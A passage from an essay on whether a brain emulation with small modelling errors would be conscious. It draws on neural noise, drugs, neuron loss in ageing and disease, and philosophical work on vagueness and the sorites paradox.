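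Systematic error that is almost invisible in single neurons can therefore be large in a population. Suppose the brain's neurons have independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, and the emulation's neurons have the same noise but also fire too much by 0.1. For a single neuron, the squared difference between emulation and brain averages 2.01, compared with 2 for two responses from the brain, which hardly any experiment would detect. But in the average of 10,000 neurons, the noise has a standard deviation of only 0.01, so the error of 0.1 is ten standard deviations.

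The formula assumes that the variance is finite. Shores questions this, citing evidence that neural noise is "pink", meaning that slow fluctuations are stronger than fast ones. The mathematician Benoit Mandelbrot classed such noise as "wild" randomness, in which extreme events are far more common than a bell curve would predict and the variance can be infinite. If neural noise were like that, averaging might not reduce the error. But pink noise can have finite variance, and a neuron's firing rate and voltage must, because both stay within limits. The slow fluctuations are a more realistic concern, because they take longer to average out.

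An emulation's errors also last longer than most of the brain's noise. A synapse that fails now may work a moment later, but a connection that a modeller has made too strong will stay too strong unless something corrects it. If such errors are independent, they will still tend to cancel out across many neurons, but not over time in any one neuron.

Leaving out the noise would itself be a systematic error. Suppose a synapse passes on 30 per cent of spikes at random, and a modeller replaces it with one that passes on every spike at 30 per cent of the strength. The average input to the next neuron is the same. But if that average is just below the neuron's threshold, random variation will sometimes make the real neuron fire when the modelled one does not. If the modeller made the same substitution throughout the brain, many neurons could fire too rarely. Rusakov and colleagues point out that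 synaptic noise can improve information transmission under some conditions. Sandberg and Bostrom suggest adding noise to an emulation with a pseudo-random number generator, a program whose output looks random although it follows a fixed rule.

Drugs show how systematic error can change experience. A dose of around 100 micrograms of LSD produces the drug's characteristic effects, mainly by stimulating one type of serotonin receptor, 5-HT2A. Volunteers who first take ketanserin, which blocks this receptor, notice much less change in perception. Propofol, a common anaesthetic, strengthens the action of GABA, the brain's main inhibitory transmitter, at one class of receptor. A surgical dose usually makes a patient unconscious within about a minute. The patient still has the same neurons with the same connections, so a model built from the connectome alone would be identical before and after the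 injection.

These doses are tiny by weight, but their effects on individual cells needn't be. Propofol noticeably prolongs inhibitory currents at the synapses where it acts, and researchers can measure this in a slice of tissue. The comparison therefore shows that a moderate error can end experience if it affects the same kind of synapse everywhere, even when every neuron and connection is in place. For example, a modeller who made all inhibitory currents last too long might, in effect, build an anaesthetised brain. The comparison doesn't show that an undetectable error in each neuron could end experience.

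### Disturbing a living brain

A limit on error based on the brain's own noise is cautious, because a brain may also survive much larger disturbances. Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda and colleagues reported an example in 2016. They trained mice to remember briefly whether to lick to the left or the right. The premotor cortex helps to hold such plans, and while a mouse was waiting, they used light to silence much of this region on one side of its brain. After they stopped, the activity that distinguished a plan to lick left from a plan to lick right quickly returned on that side, but not if they had silenced both sides at once.

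The intact side apparently supplied what the other had lost. The brain could recover from losing activity across a large area because it held the same information elsewhere, but it lacked that protection when the light disrupted both copies. An emulation would need to reproduce the connections between the two sides to recover in this way. An error in the neuron model would affect both sides, as the light did in the second case.

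Other experiments have found effects from very small disturbances. In a study published in 2008, Arthur Houweling and Michael Brecht trained rats to respond when they felt weak electrical stimulation in the cortical area for whisker touch, then stimulated single neurons there. The rats responded slightly more often than without stimulation, although the effect varied greatly from cell to cell. Ribeiro and colleagues also cite experiments in which bursts of spikes in the deep layers of cortex altered the state of the whole brain.

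Houweling and Brecht had trained their rats to notice faint signals in that part of the cortex, but a burst of spikes in one cell still usually produced no response. The result suggests that one neuron can occasionally change a close decision. An emulation with a fault in that neuron might then choose differently from the original, which would matter to anyone who wanted it to match the original's behaviour exactly. Concluding that the fault could determine whether the emulation felt anything at all would be a much larger step.

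### The comparison with artificial networks

Artificial neural networks also tolerate a lot of damage. Engineers routinely prune them (delete many of the connections) and quantise them (round each connection strength to one of a small number of values), and the networks often work almost as well afterwards. In an online discussion of the Eon fly, one commenter took this as a good sign for imperfect emulations, arguing that brains should be at least as robust because they evolved to work in noisier conditions than computer chips do. The commenter also thought that individual neurons matter less in large brains than in small ones, so crude neuron models might work better in a human emulation than in a worm emulation.

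Another participant replied that rounding produces mostly independent errors, whereas a wrong neuron model produces the same error everywhere, and gave LSD as an example. They added that even large brains have some systems that rely on relatively few neurons.

The first commenter answered that LSD's effect is already clear in a small group of neurons in a dish, rather than imperceptible there and catastrophic only in a whole brain. Modellers could therefore detect a similar fault by comparing their simulated neurons with a small sample of living tissue. Each comparison would rule out some systematic errors, and after enough of them, the remaining errors might be independent and small enough for the brain's natural robustness to handle. The commenter admitted that nobody knows how many comparisons would be enough, and that the only way to find out is to try.

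This is a reasonable answer to the example of LSD, but the argument from artificial networks is weaker than it looks. Engineers usually choose which connections to prune, often starting with the weakest, and they commonly retrain the network afterwards to repair the damage. They also test the result and discard versions that work badly. Someone who emulates a brain from a scan can't choose which measurements will be wrong. Retraining would require recordings of the original brain's activity, and no more recordings could be made if the scan destroyed the brain.

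Comparison with living tissue can also miss errors, because a small sample can reveal an error only if the relevant process is active during the test. The second participant pointed out that a model without some signalling pathway may work well until the brain needs that pathway. For example, an emulation tested against a calm, awake brain could pass every test and still fail the first time it was frightened or fell asleep.

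## The comparison with neurons lost in ageing

The number of neurons people lose in ordinary ageing partly determines how strongly ageing supports the case for an imperfect emulation. For decades, most anatomists greatly overestimated that number.

### How many neurons people lose

In 1955 and 1970 the anatomist Harold Brody published counts of neurons in slices of cortex from people aged 18 to 95. In two regions, the density of neurons in the oldest people was about half that in the youngest. In two other regions it was 20 to 30 per cent lower, and in two more he found no significant change. The result became famous, and several later studies seemed to confirm it.

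*Are Neurons Lost from the Primate Cerebral Cortex during Normal Aging?* (Peters, 1998) reviews two explanations for these large losses. Young brains shrink as much as 15 per cent more than old ones when laboratories process the tissue for microscopy. This packs young neurons closer together, which makes old brains look depleted by comparison. Some of the old brains may also have come from people with undiagnosed Alzheimer's disease, which kills neurons.

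Pakkenberg and Gundersen (1997), in *Neocortical neuron number in humans*, estimated the total number of neurons, rather than just their density, in the neocortex, the folded outer layer that makes up most of the human cortex. They focused a microscope at different depths in a thick slice and counted the cells inside a box of known size. They then multiplied the density by the volume of the neocortex to get the total. If tissue shrinks, the density of neurons rises and the volume falls, so the total stays the same.

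They examined 94 brains from the general Danish population (62 men and 32 women, aged about 20 to 90). The men had 23 billion neocortical neurons on average and the women 19 billion. In both sexes the total fell by about 10 per cent over the age range. Spread evenly over 70 years, that is about 0.14 per cent a year, or 4 neurons per million a day. In *Stereological estimation of total cell numbers*, Walløe, Pakkenberg and Fabricius (2014) put the loss at about 85,000 neurons a day, or roughly one a second.

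Nobody can count the neurons in the same brain twice, so these figures come from comparing old people with different, younger people. The older group grew up with poorer food and medical care and may have had fewer neurons to begin with. Neuron counts also vary much more between individuals than between age groups. The Danish totals ranged from 14.7 to 32 billion, so a man who has lost a tenth of his neurons may still have far more than another man had at twenty.

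Later counts suggest that healthy people may lose even less. Walløe and colleagues report that eight people aged 94 to 105 had as many neocortical neurons as women aged 65 to 85, either because they had lost fewer or because they had started with more. In *The influence of age and sex on the absolute cell numbers*, Castro-Fonseca, Morais and colleagues (2023) found no significant fall with age in the number of cortical neurons among 43 people aged 25 to 87. They dissolved cortical tissue into a suspension of cell nuclei, then stained and counted the neuronal nuclei. They included only people with no cognitive decline and no diagnosable brain disease, a check that Pakkenberg and Gundersen had not made.

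But 43 brains are too few to rule out a 10 per cent loss. The counts varied so much from person to person that a steady loss of that size would have produced a correlation with age of only about −0.12. The correlation in the data was −0.08, and chance often produces larger correlations than either in a sample this small. The average total was 10.2 billion, about half the Danish figure, and researchers still don't agree on the normal number. A healthy person probably loses between almost none and a tenth of her cortical neurons.

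A brain can change a great deal without losing neurons. Older brains weigh less, and Peters describes evidence that large cortical neurons shrink with age. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues found about 25 per cent fewer non-neuronal cells in the frontal lobes of older people. *Aging and the human neocortex* reports that young adults have 150,000 to 180,000 kilometres of myelinated fibres, which are insulated and carry signals over longer distances, and that their total length falls greatly with age.

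Synapse loss is harder to measure. *Synaptic changes in psychiatric and neurological disorders* reviews five studies that scanned healthy people after injecting them with a radioactive tracer that binds to a synaptic protein. On one measure, older people consistently had less of the protein, but on another the difference was smaller or absent.

These changes may affect old people's thinking more than dead neurons do. Old rhesus monkeys get worse at several kinds of mental task, and there is no sign that they develop Alzheimer's disease. But according to Peters, researchers who compared the primary visual cortex of young and old monkeys found no loss of neurons.

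### The argument from dead neurons

Byrnes's remark that a dead neuron is "a 0% accurate model of a live neuron" can be expanded into an argument. A dead neuron does nothing the live one did, yet people who have lost many neurons are still conscious and still themselves. Therefore neither consciousness nor remaining the same person requires an exact copy of every neuron.

This is a good argument, and it doesn't depend on whether the Danish or the Brazilian count is right, because the death of a single neuron would be enough. A person with 20 billion cortical neurons does not lose consciousness when one of them dies.

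Anyone hoping to build an emulation needs to know how much error is acceptable and of what kind. Even if a brain can lose 10 per cent of its neurons, it does not follow that an emulation can be 10 per cent inaccurate. Dead neurons differ from inaccurate ones in several ways, and some of these differences undermine the inference.

### Missing signals and wrong signals

A badly modelled neuron can be worse than a dead one, because a death removes only the signals the neuron was sending, while a malfunction can add a much larger number of wrong ones. Suppose a cell receives input from 1,000 neurons that each fire 5 times a second, or 5,000 spikes a second in total. If one of the neurons dies, the cell loses 5 spikes a second, or 0.1 per cent of its input. If a faulty model of that neuron instead fires constantly at 200 spikes a second, the cell receives 195 too many each second, an error 39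 times as large.

Even a part that fires at the right average rate can do more harm than a dead neuron. Let a neuron's output vary around its average with variance σ². If the neuron dies and its neighbours adjust to make up for the missing average, the remaining error is the variation they no longer receive, which has variance σ². Now let an artificial part take the neuron's place, with the same average and the same variance, and with a correlation of c between its output and what the neuron would have sent. The variance of the error is then

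σ² + σ² − 2cσ² = 2σ²(1 − c)

If the part fires at times unrelated to the neuron's (c = 0), it has twice the error variance of a dead neuron. It is better than a dead neuron once c exceeds 0.5, and at c = 0.95 its error variance is a tenth of the dead neuron's.

This gives the defender a good reply, because a reasonable model of a neuron gets most of its output right and so should do less damage than the neuron's death. Beniaguev's model explains about 95 per cent of the variance in voltage, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.97, though the correlation for spikes could be lower.

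Epilepsy is an extreme case of wrong signals. In *Default-mode network activity is retained in the isolated hemisphere*, Bauer, Gauvry and colleagues (2026) studied 26 people who had undergone hemispherotomy, an operation for severe epilepsy that drugs can't control. The surgeon disconnects the diseased half of the brain but leaves much of it alive inside the skull. Of the 26 people, 23 were free of seizures when they were scanned. Doctors offer the operation because a patient can be better off with no signals from a hemisphere that would otherwise spread seizures.

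A seizure that spreads through both hemispheres usually makes a person unconscious within seconds, even though almost all of their neurons are still alive. Counting working cells is therefore not enough to judge how well a brain is working. But huge numbers of neurons fire together in a seizure, so we can't use this comparison to estimate how much harm small, scattered errors would do.

### Slow loss and sudden loss

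Sudden brain injuries are a fairer comparison than ageing, because an emulation would have all its errors from the moment someone switched it on. Ageing removes only 4 neurons per million a day, which gives the surviving cells time to adjust their connections.

Fisher, Albrechtsen and colleagues (2022), in *Case Report*, describe a man who had a stroke at 39 that destroyed almost all of his right hemisphere. His brain swelled, he became barely responsive, and surgeons removed part of his skull to relieve the pressure. Two years later he could walk with a cane, and his language was intact. After three years he went back to part-time work as a graphic designer.

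At 45 he was fully alert and spoke fluently. He scored in the low normal range on most tests, although he had trouble recognising incomplete pictures. He was still weak on his left side and blind in the left half of his visual field.

Brain scans showed unusually strong links between different networks in his remaining hemisphere. Fisher and colleagues mention a similar pattern in six adults who had a hemisphere removed or disconnected in childhood. The links may have helped him recover, but nobody had scanned him in this way before the stroke, so he may have had some of them already.

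The case shows that consciousness can survive a large and sudden loss. The man's recovery took years, however, so adaptation may still have mattered. An emulation could perhaps adapt too, if its makers had correctly copied the rules by which synapses change with experience. It might start out confused and gradually correct some of its errors. If the rules were wrong, though, experience could make the emulation less accurate.

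### Small errors in every part

If one neuron in ten dies and the rest work perfectly, the brain's neurons are 90 per cent accurate on average. The average is the same if every neuron is 10 per cent wrong, but then there are no intact neurons to compensate for the damaged ones. The man who had the stroke could rely on a whole working hemisphere, whereas an emulation with the same flawed neuron model throughout would have systematic errors and no intact part to rely on.

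The best reply is that ageing also affects almost every part of the brain. Even if no neurons died, a brain at eighty would have a shorter total length of fibre, some smaller cells and probably fewer synapses than it had at twenty. These widespread changes resemble an inaccurate emulation more closely than scattered cell deaths do. They affect how people think, yet healthy old people are plainly conscious. Castro-Fonseca and colleagues note that tests can detect a decline in processing speed and working memory after the third decade of life, while vocabulary usually keeps growing.

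This reply is limited because nobody has measured the changes in the units that modellers use. The way a typical neuron turns input into spikes might change by 2 per cent or by 30 per cent between the ages of twenty and eighty. Without that measurement, modellers can't use ageing to work out how much error per neuron is safe. Some modelling errors, such as leaving out a whole class of signalling molecules, also have no counterpart in normal ageing.

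### Which neurons are lost

Some small groups of neurons are disproportionately important. Parkinson's disease kills neurons in the substantia nigra, a deep brain region that supplies dopamine to circuits controlling movement. Estimates of the share lost by the time symptoms appear vary. *Early Degeneration of Both Dopaminergic and Serotonergic Axons* argues for about 30 per cent and disputes the often-repeated figure of 50 per cent. Counts in *Predominance of Ferroptotic Cell Death Mechanisms in Substantia Nigra Neurodegeneration* point to about 40 per cent at diagnosis, and *Levodopa treatment* gives a range of 30 to 70 per cent.

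On any of these estimates, the brain can lose a substantial share of an important group of cells before anyone notices. According to *Lasting Impact*, even healthy people lose about a third of the neurons in this region between the ages of 20 and 90, far more than Pakkenberg and Gundersen found in the neocortex. When the losses become too great, patients develop stiffness, slowness and tremor. They remain conscious, although the disease can eventually affect thinking.

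Arendt, Brückner and colleagues (2015), in *Early neurone loss in Alzheimer's disease*, compared 101 people at different stages of the disease with 19 healthy people of about the same age. They counted neurons in the nucleus basalis, the locus coeruleus and the second layer of the entorhinal cortex. The first two are small groups of cells beneath the cortex that supply it with the signalling chemicals acetylcholine and noradrenaline. The entorhinal cortex sends signals to the hippocampus, which is essential for forming memories. The average losses, in per cent, were as follows.

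| Stage | Nucleus basalis | Locus coeruleus | Entorhinal cortex, layer II |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before symptoms | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Mild impairment | 14 | 13 | 12 |
| Mild dementia | 33 | 34 | 27 |
| Moderate dementia | 61 | 46 | 40 |
| Severe dementia | 83 | 71 | 57 |

The losses before symptoms were too small to distinguish from chance. By the stage of mild impairment they had reached 12 to 14 per cent, slightly more than the share of neocortical neurons that the Danish study attributes to normal ageing. Cell death may not be the only cause of the impairment, since Alzheimer's disease also destroys synapses and fills cells with abnormal protein. But similar percentages of cell loss can evidently accompany very different results, depending on where the cells are.

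The locus coeruleus had only about 17,500 neurons in the healthy brains, fewer than the neocortex loses in a day by the Danish estimate. A modeller could get all of them wrong and still have an error rate of less than one neuron in a million. But these neurons send noradrenaline throughout the cortex, so the mistake would affect the whole cortex.

People with severe dementia are usually still conscious. They can be frightened or in pain, and many enjoy music. Dementia damages memory first, so a similar pattern of errors in an emulation would cast more doubt on whether it is the same person than on whether it has experiences.

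The cerebellum, at the back of the brain, is the opposite case. In *Small but Mighty*, Fiez and Stoodley (2024) estimate that it has over 50 billion neurons, more than half the brain's total. A few people are born without a cerebellum and are still conscious. Every well-studied case involved problems with movement, such as late walking or slurred speech, and cognitive problems, such as delayed language or poor results at school. Fiez and Stoodley call the popular claim that these people have no problems a myth.

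The evidence from people born without a cerebellum is limited. *Cerebellar Agenesis and Bilateral Polimicrogyria Associated with Rare Variants* describes the condition as rare and the data on living patients as few and inconsistent, and notes that small remnants of the cerebellum are usually present. These patients also developed without a normal cerebellum, so they never had to adapt to losing one. Still, a person can be conscious while lacking more than half the usual number of neurons, and a much smaller loss elsewhere in the brain can be disabling.

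In the cerebellum, too, an overall neuron count can hide local losses during normal ageing. Walløe and colleagues describe a study of 19 men aged 19 to 84 that found no overall loss of cerebellar neurons with age, but a 40 per cent loss in the anterior lobe, which helps to control posture and walking.

Bauer's hemispherotomy patients varied widely too. The 22 with recorded IQ scores ranged from 47 to 102. The operation was only one reason for this, because the patients had different brain diseases and many had been ill since infancy. But all of them had lost the use of a hemisphere, so describing each as having half a brain would hide most of the differences between them.

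An emulation's builders should therefore report where its errors are, as well as their average size. A fault that imitated Parkinson's disease would ruin an emulated pianist's playing, but it would be weak evidence that the emulation wasn't conscious.

### What was left was alive

None of the people in these studies had a nonliving substitute for their lost neurons. The man who had the stroke still had billions of living neurons, and so does a person with severe dementia. A biological naturalist can therefore accept all of these findings and still conclude that consciousness needs living neurons, though not all of them.

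Living tissue may not be sufficient either. In eight of the disconnected hemispheres, Bauer and colleagues found activity in the default-mode network, a set of regions that is more active when people daydream or remember. They consider this activity necessary for consciousness but not proof of it. *Complete hemispherotomy leads to lateralized functional organization and lower level of consciousness* describes two patients in whom blood flow in the disconnected hemisphere was well below normal, though its networks were still organised. Such a hemisphere cannot report whether it is experiencing anything, because the surgeon has cut the connections it would need to reply.

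Ageing and injury can show that a mind survives without an exact copy of every neuron, but not that it would survive without living neurons, because in all these cases the brain lost only some of its neurons. This objection applies equally to a perfect emulation, so it is no special problem for one with a few faults. But anyone defending emulation then needs another argument that a perfect emulation would be conscious.

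## The argument that a small gap cannot make a categorical difference

Someone who wants to defend an imperfect emulation without relying on living neurons can start from a perfect one:

1. A perfect functional duplicate of a conscious brain is conscious.
2. An emulation with a tiny error differs only slightly from that duplicate.
3. So slight a difference cannot remove consciousness.

Therefore, an emulation with a tiny error is conscious.

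The conclusion follows from the premises, and each premise sounds modest, but there are reasons to doubt all of them.

### The perfect duplicate

Chalmers's principle of organisational invariance implies that a perfect functional duplicate of a conscious brain would be conscious. Chalmers supports the principle with a thought experiment in which silicon parts replace a brain's neurons one by one. Biological naturalists reject the principle, and the small-gap argument gives them no reason to reconsider, because it assumes that a perfect functional duplicate would be conscious.

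Someone could also accept the principle but doubt that the duplicate could exist. Mogensen (2024) points out in *How to Resist the Fading Qualia Argument* that the principle is only conditional, so that *if* something has the same organisation as a conscious brain, it has the same experiences. That could be true even if the laws of nature allowed only living tissue to have that organisation. Benitez, Pennartz and Senn (2024), in *The conductor model of consciousness, our neuromorphic twins, and the human-AI deal*, describe a similar objection, that neurons and computer chips are so different that nobody could faithfully replace even one neuron with a chip. They reply that the differences between biological and artificial brains are "vanishing" as engineers design hardware that works more like the brain.

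A difference can keep shrinking without ever reaching zero. Suppose physics prevents any artificial neuron from having an error below 2 per cent. The defender would then have to show that an error of 2 per cent is harmless. Showing that an error of 0.01 per cent is harmless would not help, because no emulation could be that accurate.

An error rate measures a difference in function, so a brain and a perfect emulation of it both have an error rate of zero, even though one consists of living cells and the other runs on a computer. Reducing an emulation's error from 1 per cent to 0.1 per cent brings it closer to the perfect emulation but makes it no more alive. If consciousness depends on the material, greater accuracy won't bring an emulation any closer to being conscious.

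### A slight difference

Whether the emulation differs "only slightly" from the duplicate depends on the measure. An error confined to the locus coeruleus, for example, involves a tiny share of the brain's neurons but affects the whole cortex.

The defender could avoid such cases by defining error as a difference in whatever matters to consciousness. A tiny error would then be unlikely to remove consciousness, but nobody could tell whether a particular emulation's error was tiny, because nobody knows what matters to consciousness. If the defender instead defines error as a difference in spikes or voltages, researchers can measure it, but the defender has to show that this definition leaves out nothing that matters to consciousness.

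### From one small error to many

The claim that such a small difference in error rate cannot remove consciousness has a narrow and a general form. The narrow form is that if an emulation with no error is conscious, so is one with an error rate of, say, 0.01 per cent. The general form is that adding 0.01 percentage points of error never makes a conscious emulation unconscious, however much error it already has.

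The general form would explain why the narrow one is true, but it proves too much. If an error rate of 0.01 per cent is harmless, so is 0.02 per cent, and therefore 0.03 per cent. After 10,000 steps the error rate is 100 per cent, and the argument implies that an emulation whose signals are unrelated to the brain's would still be conscious.

This is a version of the sorites paradox, usually credited to Eubulides, a philosopher of the fourth century BC. One grain of wheat does not make a heap, and adding one grain never turns a non-heap into a heap, so a million grains don't make a heap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* notes that the argument also works in reverse, by removing grains from a heap one at a time to conclude that a single grain is a heap. The argument about emulations can be reversed too. If the useless emulation is unconscious, and correcting 0.01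 percentage points of error can never produce consciousness, then the perfect emulation is unconscious.

Wright (1975), in *On the Coherence of Vague Predicates*, introduced the idea of tolerance to describe words like "heap". A large change can make a tolerant predicate stop applying, but it seems that one very small change never can. Wright traced this to how people use such words. They judge by eye whether something is a heap, and the word would be useless for this if they had to count the grains.

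Wright was mainly interested in what this implies about language. *Language-Mastery and the Sorites Paradox* (1976), a shorter version of the same work, discusses the assumption that a precise theory could describe what people learn when they learn a vague language. If the rules for "heap" included tolerance, a speaker who followed them could conclude that the same pile both is and isn't a heap.

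His explanation of tolerance doesn't apply easily to emulations. People don't learn the word "conscious" by judging error rates by eye, so the word's ordinary use gives no reason to think that a small change in an emulation could never matter. Support for that claim has to come from facts about brains and experience.

### Three responses to the paradox

Graff (1997), in *The Phenomena of Vagueness*, gives the example of a thin man who weighs 100 pounds. If a thin man always stays thin when he gains an ounce (the tolerance principle), this man will still be thin after gaining 400 pounds. She reports that philosophers commonly reject the principle for this reason, but adds that rejecting it doesn't solve the paradox, because a solution should also explain what is wrong with a principle that seems obviously true.

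Epistemicists hold that vague words have sharp boundaries that nobody can discover. On this view, one particular grain turns a pile into a heap. Timothy Williamson, a leading epistemicist, thinks that the way people use a word fixes its boundary, but in too complicated a way for anyone to work out where it lies. Close to the boundary, someone who correctly calls a pile a heap is right only by luck. If the same is true of emulations, consciousness might end at an error rate of exactly 31.47 per cent, or at 0.001 per cent, and nobody could find out which.

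Even epistemicists admit that this is hard to believe. It is especially strange for consciousness, because the way people use words might determine where "heap" stops applying but surely can't determine whether an emulation is in pain. An epistemicist can reply that usage determines only which property "pain" refers to, and that the emulation has or lacks that property whatever anyone says.

Supervaluationists think that people have never decided exactly where a heap begins, so there are many equally acceptable places to draw the line. On their view, a sentence is true if it is true for every acceptable place to draw the line, false if it is false for every one, and otherwise neither. Philosophers call this last case a truth-value gap. Suppose the acceptable limits for a conscious emulation ranged from 5 to 20 per cent error. An emulation with 1 per cent error would be conscious and one with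 50 per cent would not. At 10 per cent, "this emulation is conscious" would be neither true nor false.

Supervaluationists hold that the tolerance principle is false, because wherever one draws the line, some small step crosses it. But no single step crosses every acceptable line, so they also have to say that some step ends consciousness, even though this isn't true of any particular step. Many people find this puzzling.

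Other philosophers hold that truth comes in degrees. Suppose "this emulation is conscious" is completely true at zero error and becomes 0.0001 less true at each of the 10,000 steps. Under a common rule, the truth of "if this emulation is conscious, so is the next" is 1 minus the drop in truth between them, or 0.9999. Each conditional is so nearly true that people readily accept it, but the drops add up until the last emulation is not conscious at all. This explains well why tolerance is tempting.

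However, degrees of truth can produce strange results when sentences are combined. A contributor to the question-and-answer site AskPhilosophers considers a number N for which "N grains can make a heap" is half true. "N + 1 grains can't make a heap" is then about half true as well. If a conjunction is as true as its less true part, "N grains can make a heap and N + 1 grains can't" is also about half true, although it seems plainly false. In *Undead argument*, Smith (2017) defends degree theories against objections about compound sentences, which he says philosophers have already rebutted several times.

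An emulation with a tiny error could be conscious on any of these theories. But we can't conclude that it must be conscious just because the error is tiny, since on all of them, not every small step in the series is harmless. None of them specifies how much error is too much.

Defenders of the perfect duplicate don't have to accept tolerance either. According to Mogensen, Chalmers denies that his argument is a sorites and allows, at least for the sake of argument, that one small change could end an experience that was already very faint.

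### Consciousness as a function of error

To see what the narrow claim can establish, let e be an emulation's error on some chosen measure, and let C(e) be how conscious the emulation is, from 0 (no experience) to 1 (the experience of a healthy waking person).

To call C continuous at e = 0 means that C(e) stays as close to C(0) as one likes if e is small enough. More exactly, for every η > 0 there is some δ > 0 such that

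|C(e) − C(0)| < η whenever 0 ≤ e < δ

If a perfect emulation is conscious, C(0) is greater than zero, and we can set η equal to C(0). Then C(e) is also greater than zero for every error e smaller than δ. Some range of error is therefore safe, but continuity does not determine how wide that range is.

Suppose that an emulation with error rate e has a degree of experience C(e), which equals 1 − e/w when e is less than w and 0 otherwise. This function is continuous for any positive w. If w is 0.2, an emulation with an error rate of 1 per cent has a C of 0.95. If w is a billionth, the same emulation has no experience. Continuity alone therefore can't show that a given emulation's error rate is low enough to preserve experience.

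If C(0) is zero, as biological naturalists believe, the argument shows nothing. Continuity would then count against the defender, implying that an emulation with a small enough error has almost no experience.

The function also shows how the narrow claim differs from the general one. If consciousness is all or nothing, C can only be 0 or 1. Continuity at e = 0 then means that C stays at 1 over some first stretch of error. Continuity at *every* value of e would mean, as in the sorites, that C never changes, because C could only get from 1 to 0 by jumping or by passing through the values between them. A defender who thinks consciousness is all or nothing should therefore claim continuity only at zero, or at least not over the whole range. If C can take intermediate values, it can be continuous everywhere and still fall to zero.

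Even continuity at zero is an assumption. Some properties disappear with the slightest change. Schwitzgebel (2023), in *Borderline consciousness*, gives the example of being exactly equal to four. The number 3.999 doesn't have this property, and still wouldn't with any finite number of nines added. If consciousness required a perfect match with one particular brain, any error would reduce C to zero.

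A small error seems very unlikely to make an emulation unconscious, because a brain doesn't stay the same from one moment to the next. Suppose an emulation of a woman's brain makes one synapse 1 per cent too strong. It might then be a perfect duplicate of the brain she would have had if she had practised the piano for another minute, and she would have been conscious with that brain. If every perfect duplicate of a conscious brain is conscious, so is this emulation, and the defender doesn't need any premise about small differences.

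This argument covers any error that turns an emulation of one conscious brain into an emulation of another possible conscious brain. Healthy brains differ considerably, so these errors could be quite large. But the argument doesn't cover omitting neuropeptides or giving every neuron the wrong response to its input, unless a living brain with the same fault would also be conscious.

### Freezing water and ignition

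Small changes in nature can have large effects. Schwitzgebel mentions that water is liquid at 0.1 °C but begins to freeze at 0 °C. A worn wooden beam bends slightly more with each added kilogram until it snaps. So nobody can defend the small-gap argument by claiming that slight differences never change what kind of thing something is.

These examples are a weaker objection to the narrow claim. Cooling water by a tenth of a degree turns it to ice only if it is already almost freezing. A tiny error could make a perfect emulation unconscious in a similar way only if the emulation was already close to a threshold.

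Evidence from living brains suggests that a small error rate would not make the difference between being conscious and not, since people stay conscious despite constant noise and the loss of many neurons. If consciousness depends only on functional organisation, an emulation should tolerate the same functional changes that a brain can. This evidence therefore gives some idea of how much error is safe, but only for errors that resemble the changes those brains survived. A systematic error that resembled the effect of an anaesthetic such as propofol might bring an emulation much closer to losing consciousness.

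Global workspace theory, which Bernard Baars proposed and Stanislas Dehaene and others developed, suggests where a threshold might be. On this theory, information becomes conscious when it becomes available to many processes across the brain, such as memory, speech and planning. The change can be sudden. If a word flashes on a screen very briefly, activity may fade in the viewer's visual areas, and she will report seeing nothing. If the word stays up slightly longer, activity may spread rapidly through much of the brain, which researchers call ignition, and she will see the word.

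Suppose an emulation's neurons respond a little too weakly. A word on a screen that only just caused ignition in the original brain might not cause it in the emulation. The emulation would then miss the word but could still see the screen and hear a telephone ringing. To remove all experience, an error would have to prevent ignition even for bright lights and loud noises. A large systematic error might do that, but a tiny one probably wouldn't, because those stimuli are far above the threshold for ignition.

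Schwitzgebel accepts that sudden transitions may be typical but doubts that they are perfectly sharp. He notes that people's responses and brain activity sometimes fall between the usual conscious and unconscious patterns. Water also takes time to freeze, and a close look would reveal intermediate states. In *Disunity and Indeterminacy in Artificial Consciousness (and Maybe in Human Consciousness Too)*, he adds that an AI system could make information available to some of its processes but not others, which might produce "half-ignitions". An emulation with faulty long-range connections might also produce them.

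He also presents a dilemma for anyone who thinks consciousness always begins and ends at a perfectly sharp line. If consciousness starts the way water freezes, with many properties changing together, then memory, attention and behaviour should change suddenly with it. The evidence from sleep, anaesthesia, infant development and other animals doesn't show such a change in every case. But if consciousness can switch on while almost nothing else changes, then it has hardly any effect on what people think or do.

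The dilemma affects whether testing an emulation could reveal a loss of consciousness. If a small error could end consciousness the way cooling freezes water, the emulation's other abilities should change noticeably at the same point, and a careful tester could look for that change. If consciousness could vanish while everything else stayed nearly the same, no test of function would detect the loss. But someone who believes consciousness could vanish like this already has a reason to doubt that functional organisation guarantees experience.

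A sharp line would be less dramatic if experience dwindled to the smallest possible amount before disappearing. Schwitzgebel compares this to money, since someone with a single penny is definitely, but only slightly, better off than someone with nothing. On this view, a tiny error should be safe for an excellent emulation, because its experience would have to shrink a lot before it disappeared. But he argues that it is hard to think of a creature with so little consciousness. A lizard has complex vision, so if it is conscious at all, it presumably experiences more than a single grey dot. The same reasoning applies to ants and snails, and anyone who keeps looking for simpler creatures may end up attributing consciousness to almost everything.

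### Whether consciousness can be borderline

Faint experience differs from borderline consciousness. A person who is nearly asleep may have only dim experience, but she definitely has some. In a borderline case, it is neither clearly true nor clearly false that there is any experience. Simon (2016), in *Vagueness and Zombies*, compares consciousness to a light, which can be bright or dim but is on if it gives off any light at all. He accepts that experience comes in degrees of intensity but denies that "this creature is conscious" comes in degrees of truth. On his view, a value of C(e) between 0 and 1 could describe only weaker experience, not a borderline case.

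Simon argues that for any borderline case of a word, there must be some description that would show a competent speaker why the case is borderline. For example, someone who hears that a man is five feet ten inches tall can see why he might be a borderline case of "tall". Simon thinks no such description is possible for consciousness. However much physical detail we give about a creature, we can still conceive of a "zombie" that fits the description but has no experience. The physical description therefore can't show that the creature is borderline. Describing a drowsy or confused state doesn't help either, because the creature could still be definitely conscious or definitely not.

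Michael Antony reaches a similar conclusion by asking what it takes to understand a vague word. To understand "bald", a person must be able to imagine a series of heads with less and less hair. Antony thinks that nothing can play the role of hair for consciousness. Having a point of view can't, because anything with a point of view is already conscious. The number of working neurons can't either, because the ordinary concept of consciousness doesn't specify any physical basis.

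Schwitzgebel replies that both arguments move too quickly from what people can describe or imagine to what exists. People try to imagine what a borderline state would be like, but a state that is definitely like something isn't borderline. He compares the attempt to asking for a sample of definite green that matches a shade on the border between green and blue. He thinks people fail to imagine borderline consciousness because the demand is impossible, so their failure is not evidence that consciousness has a sharp boundary.

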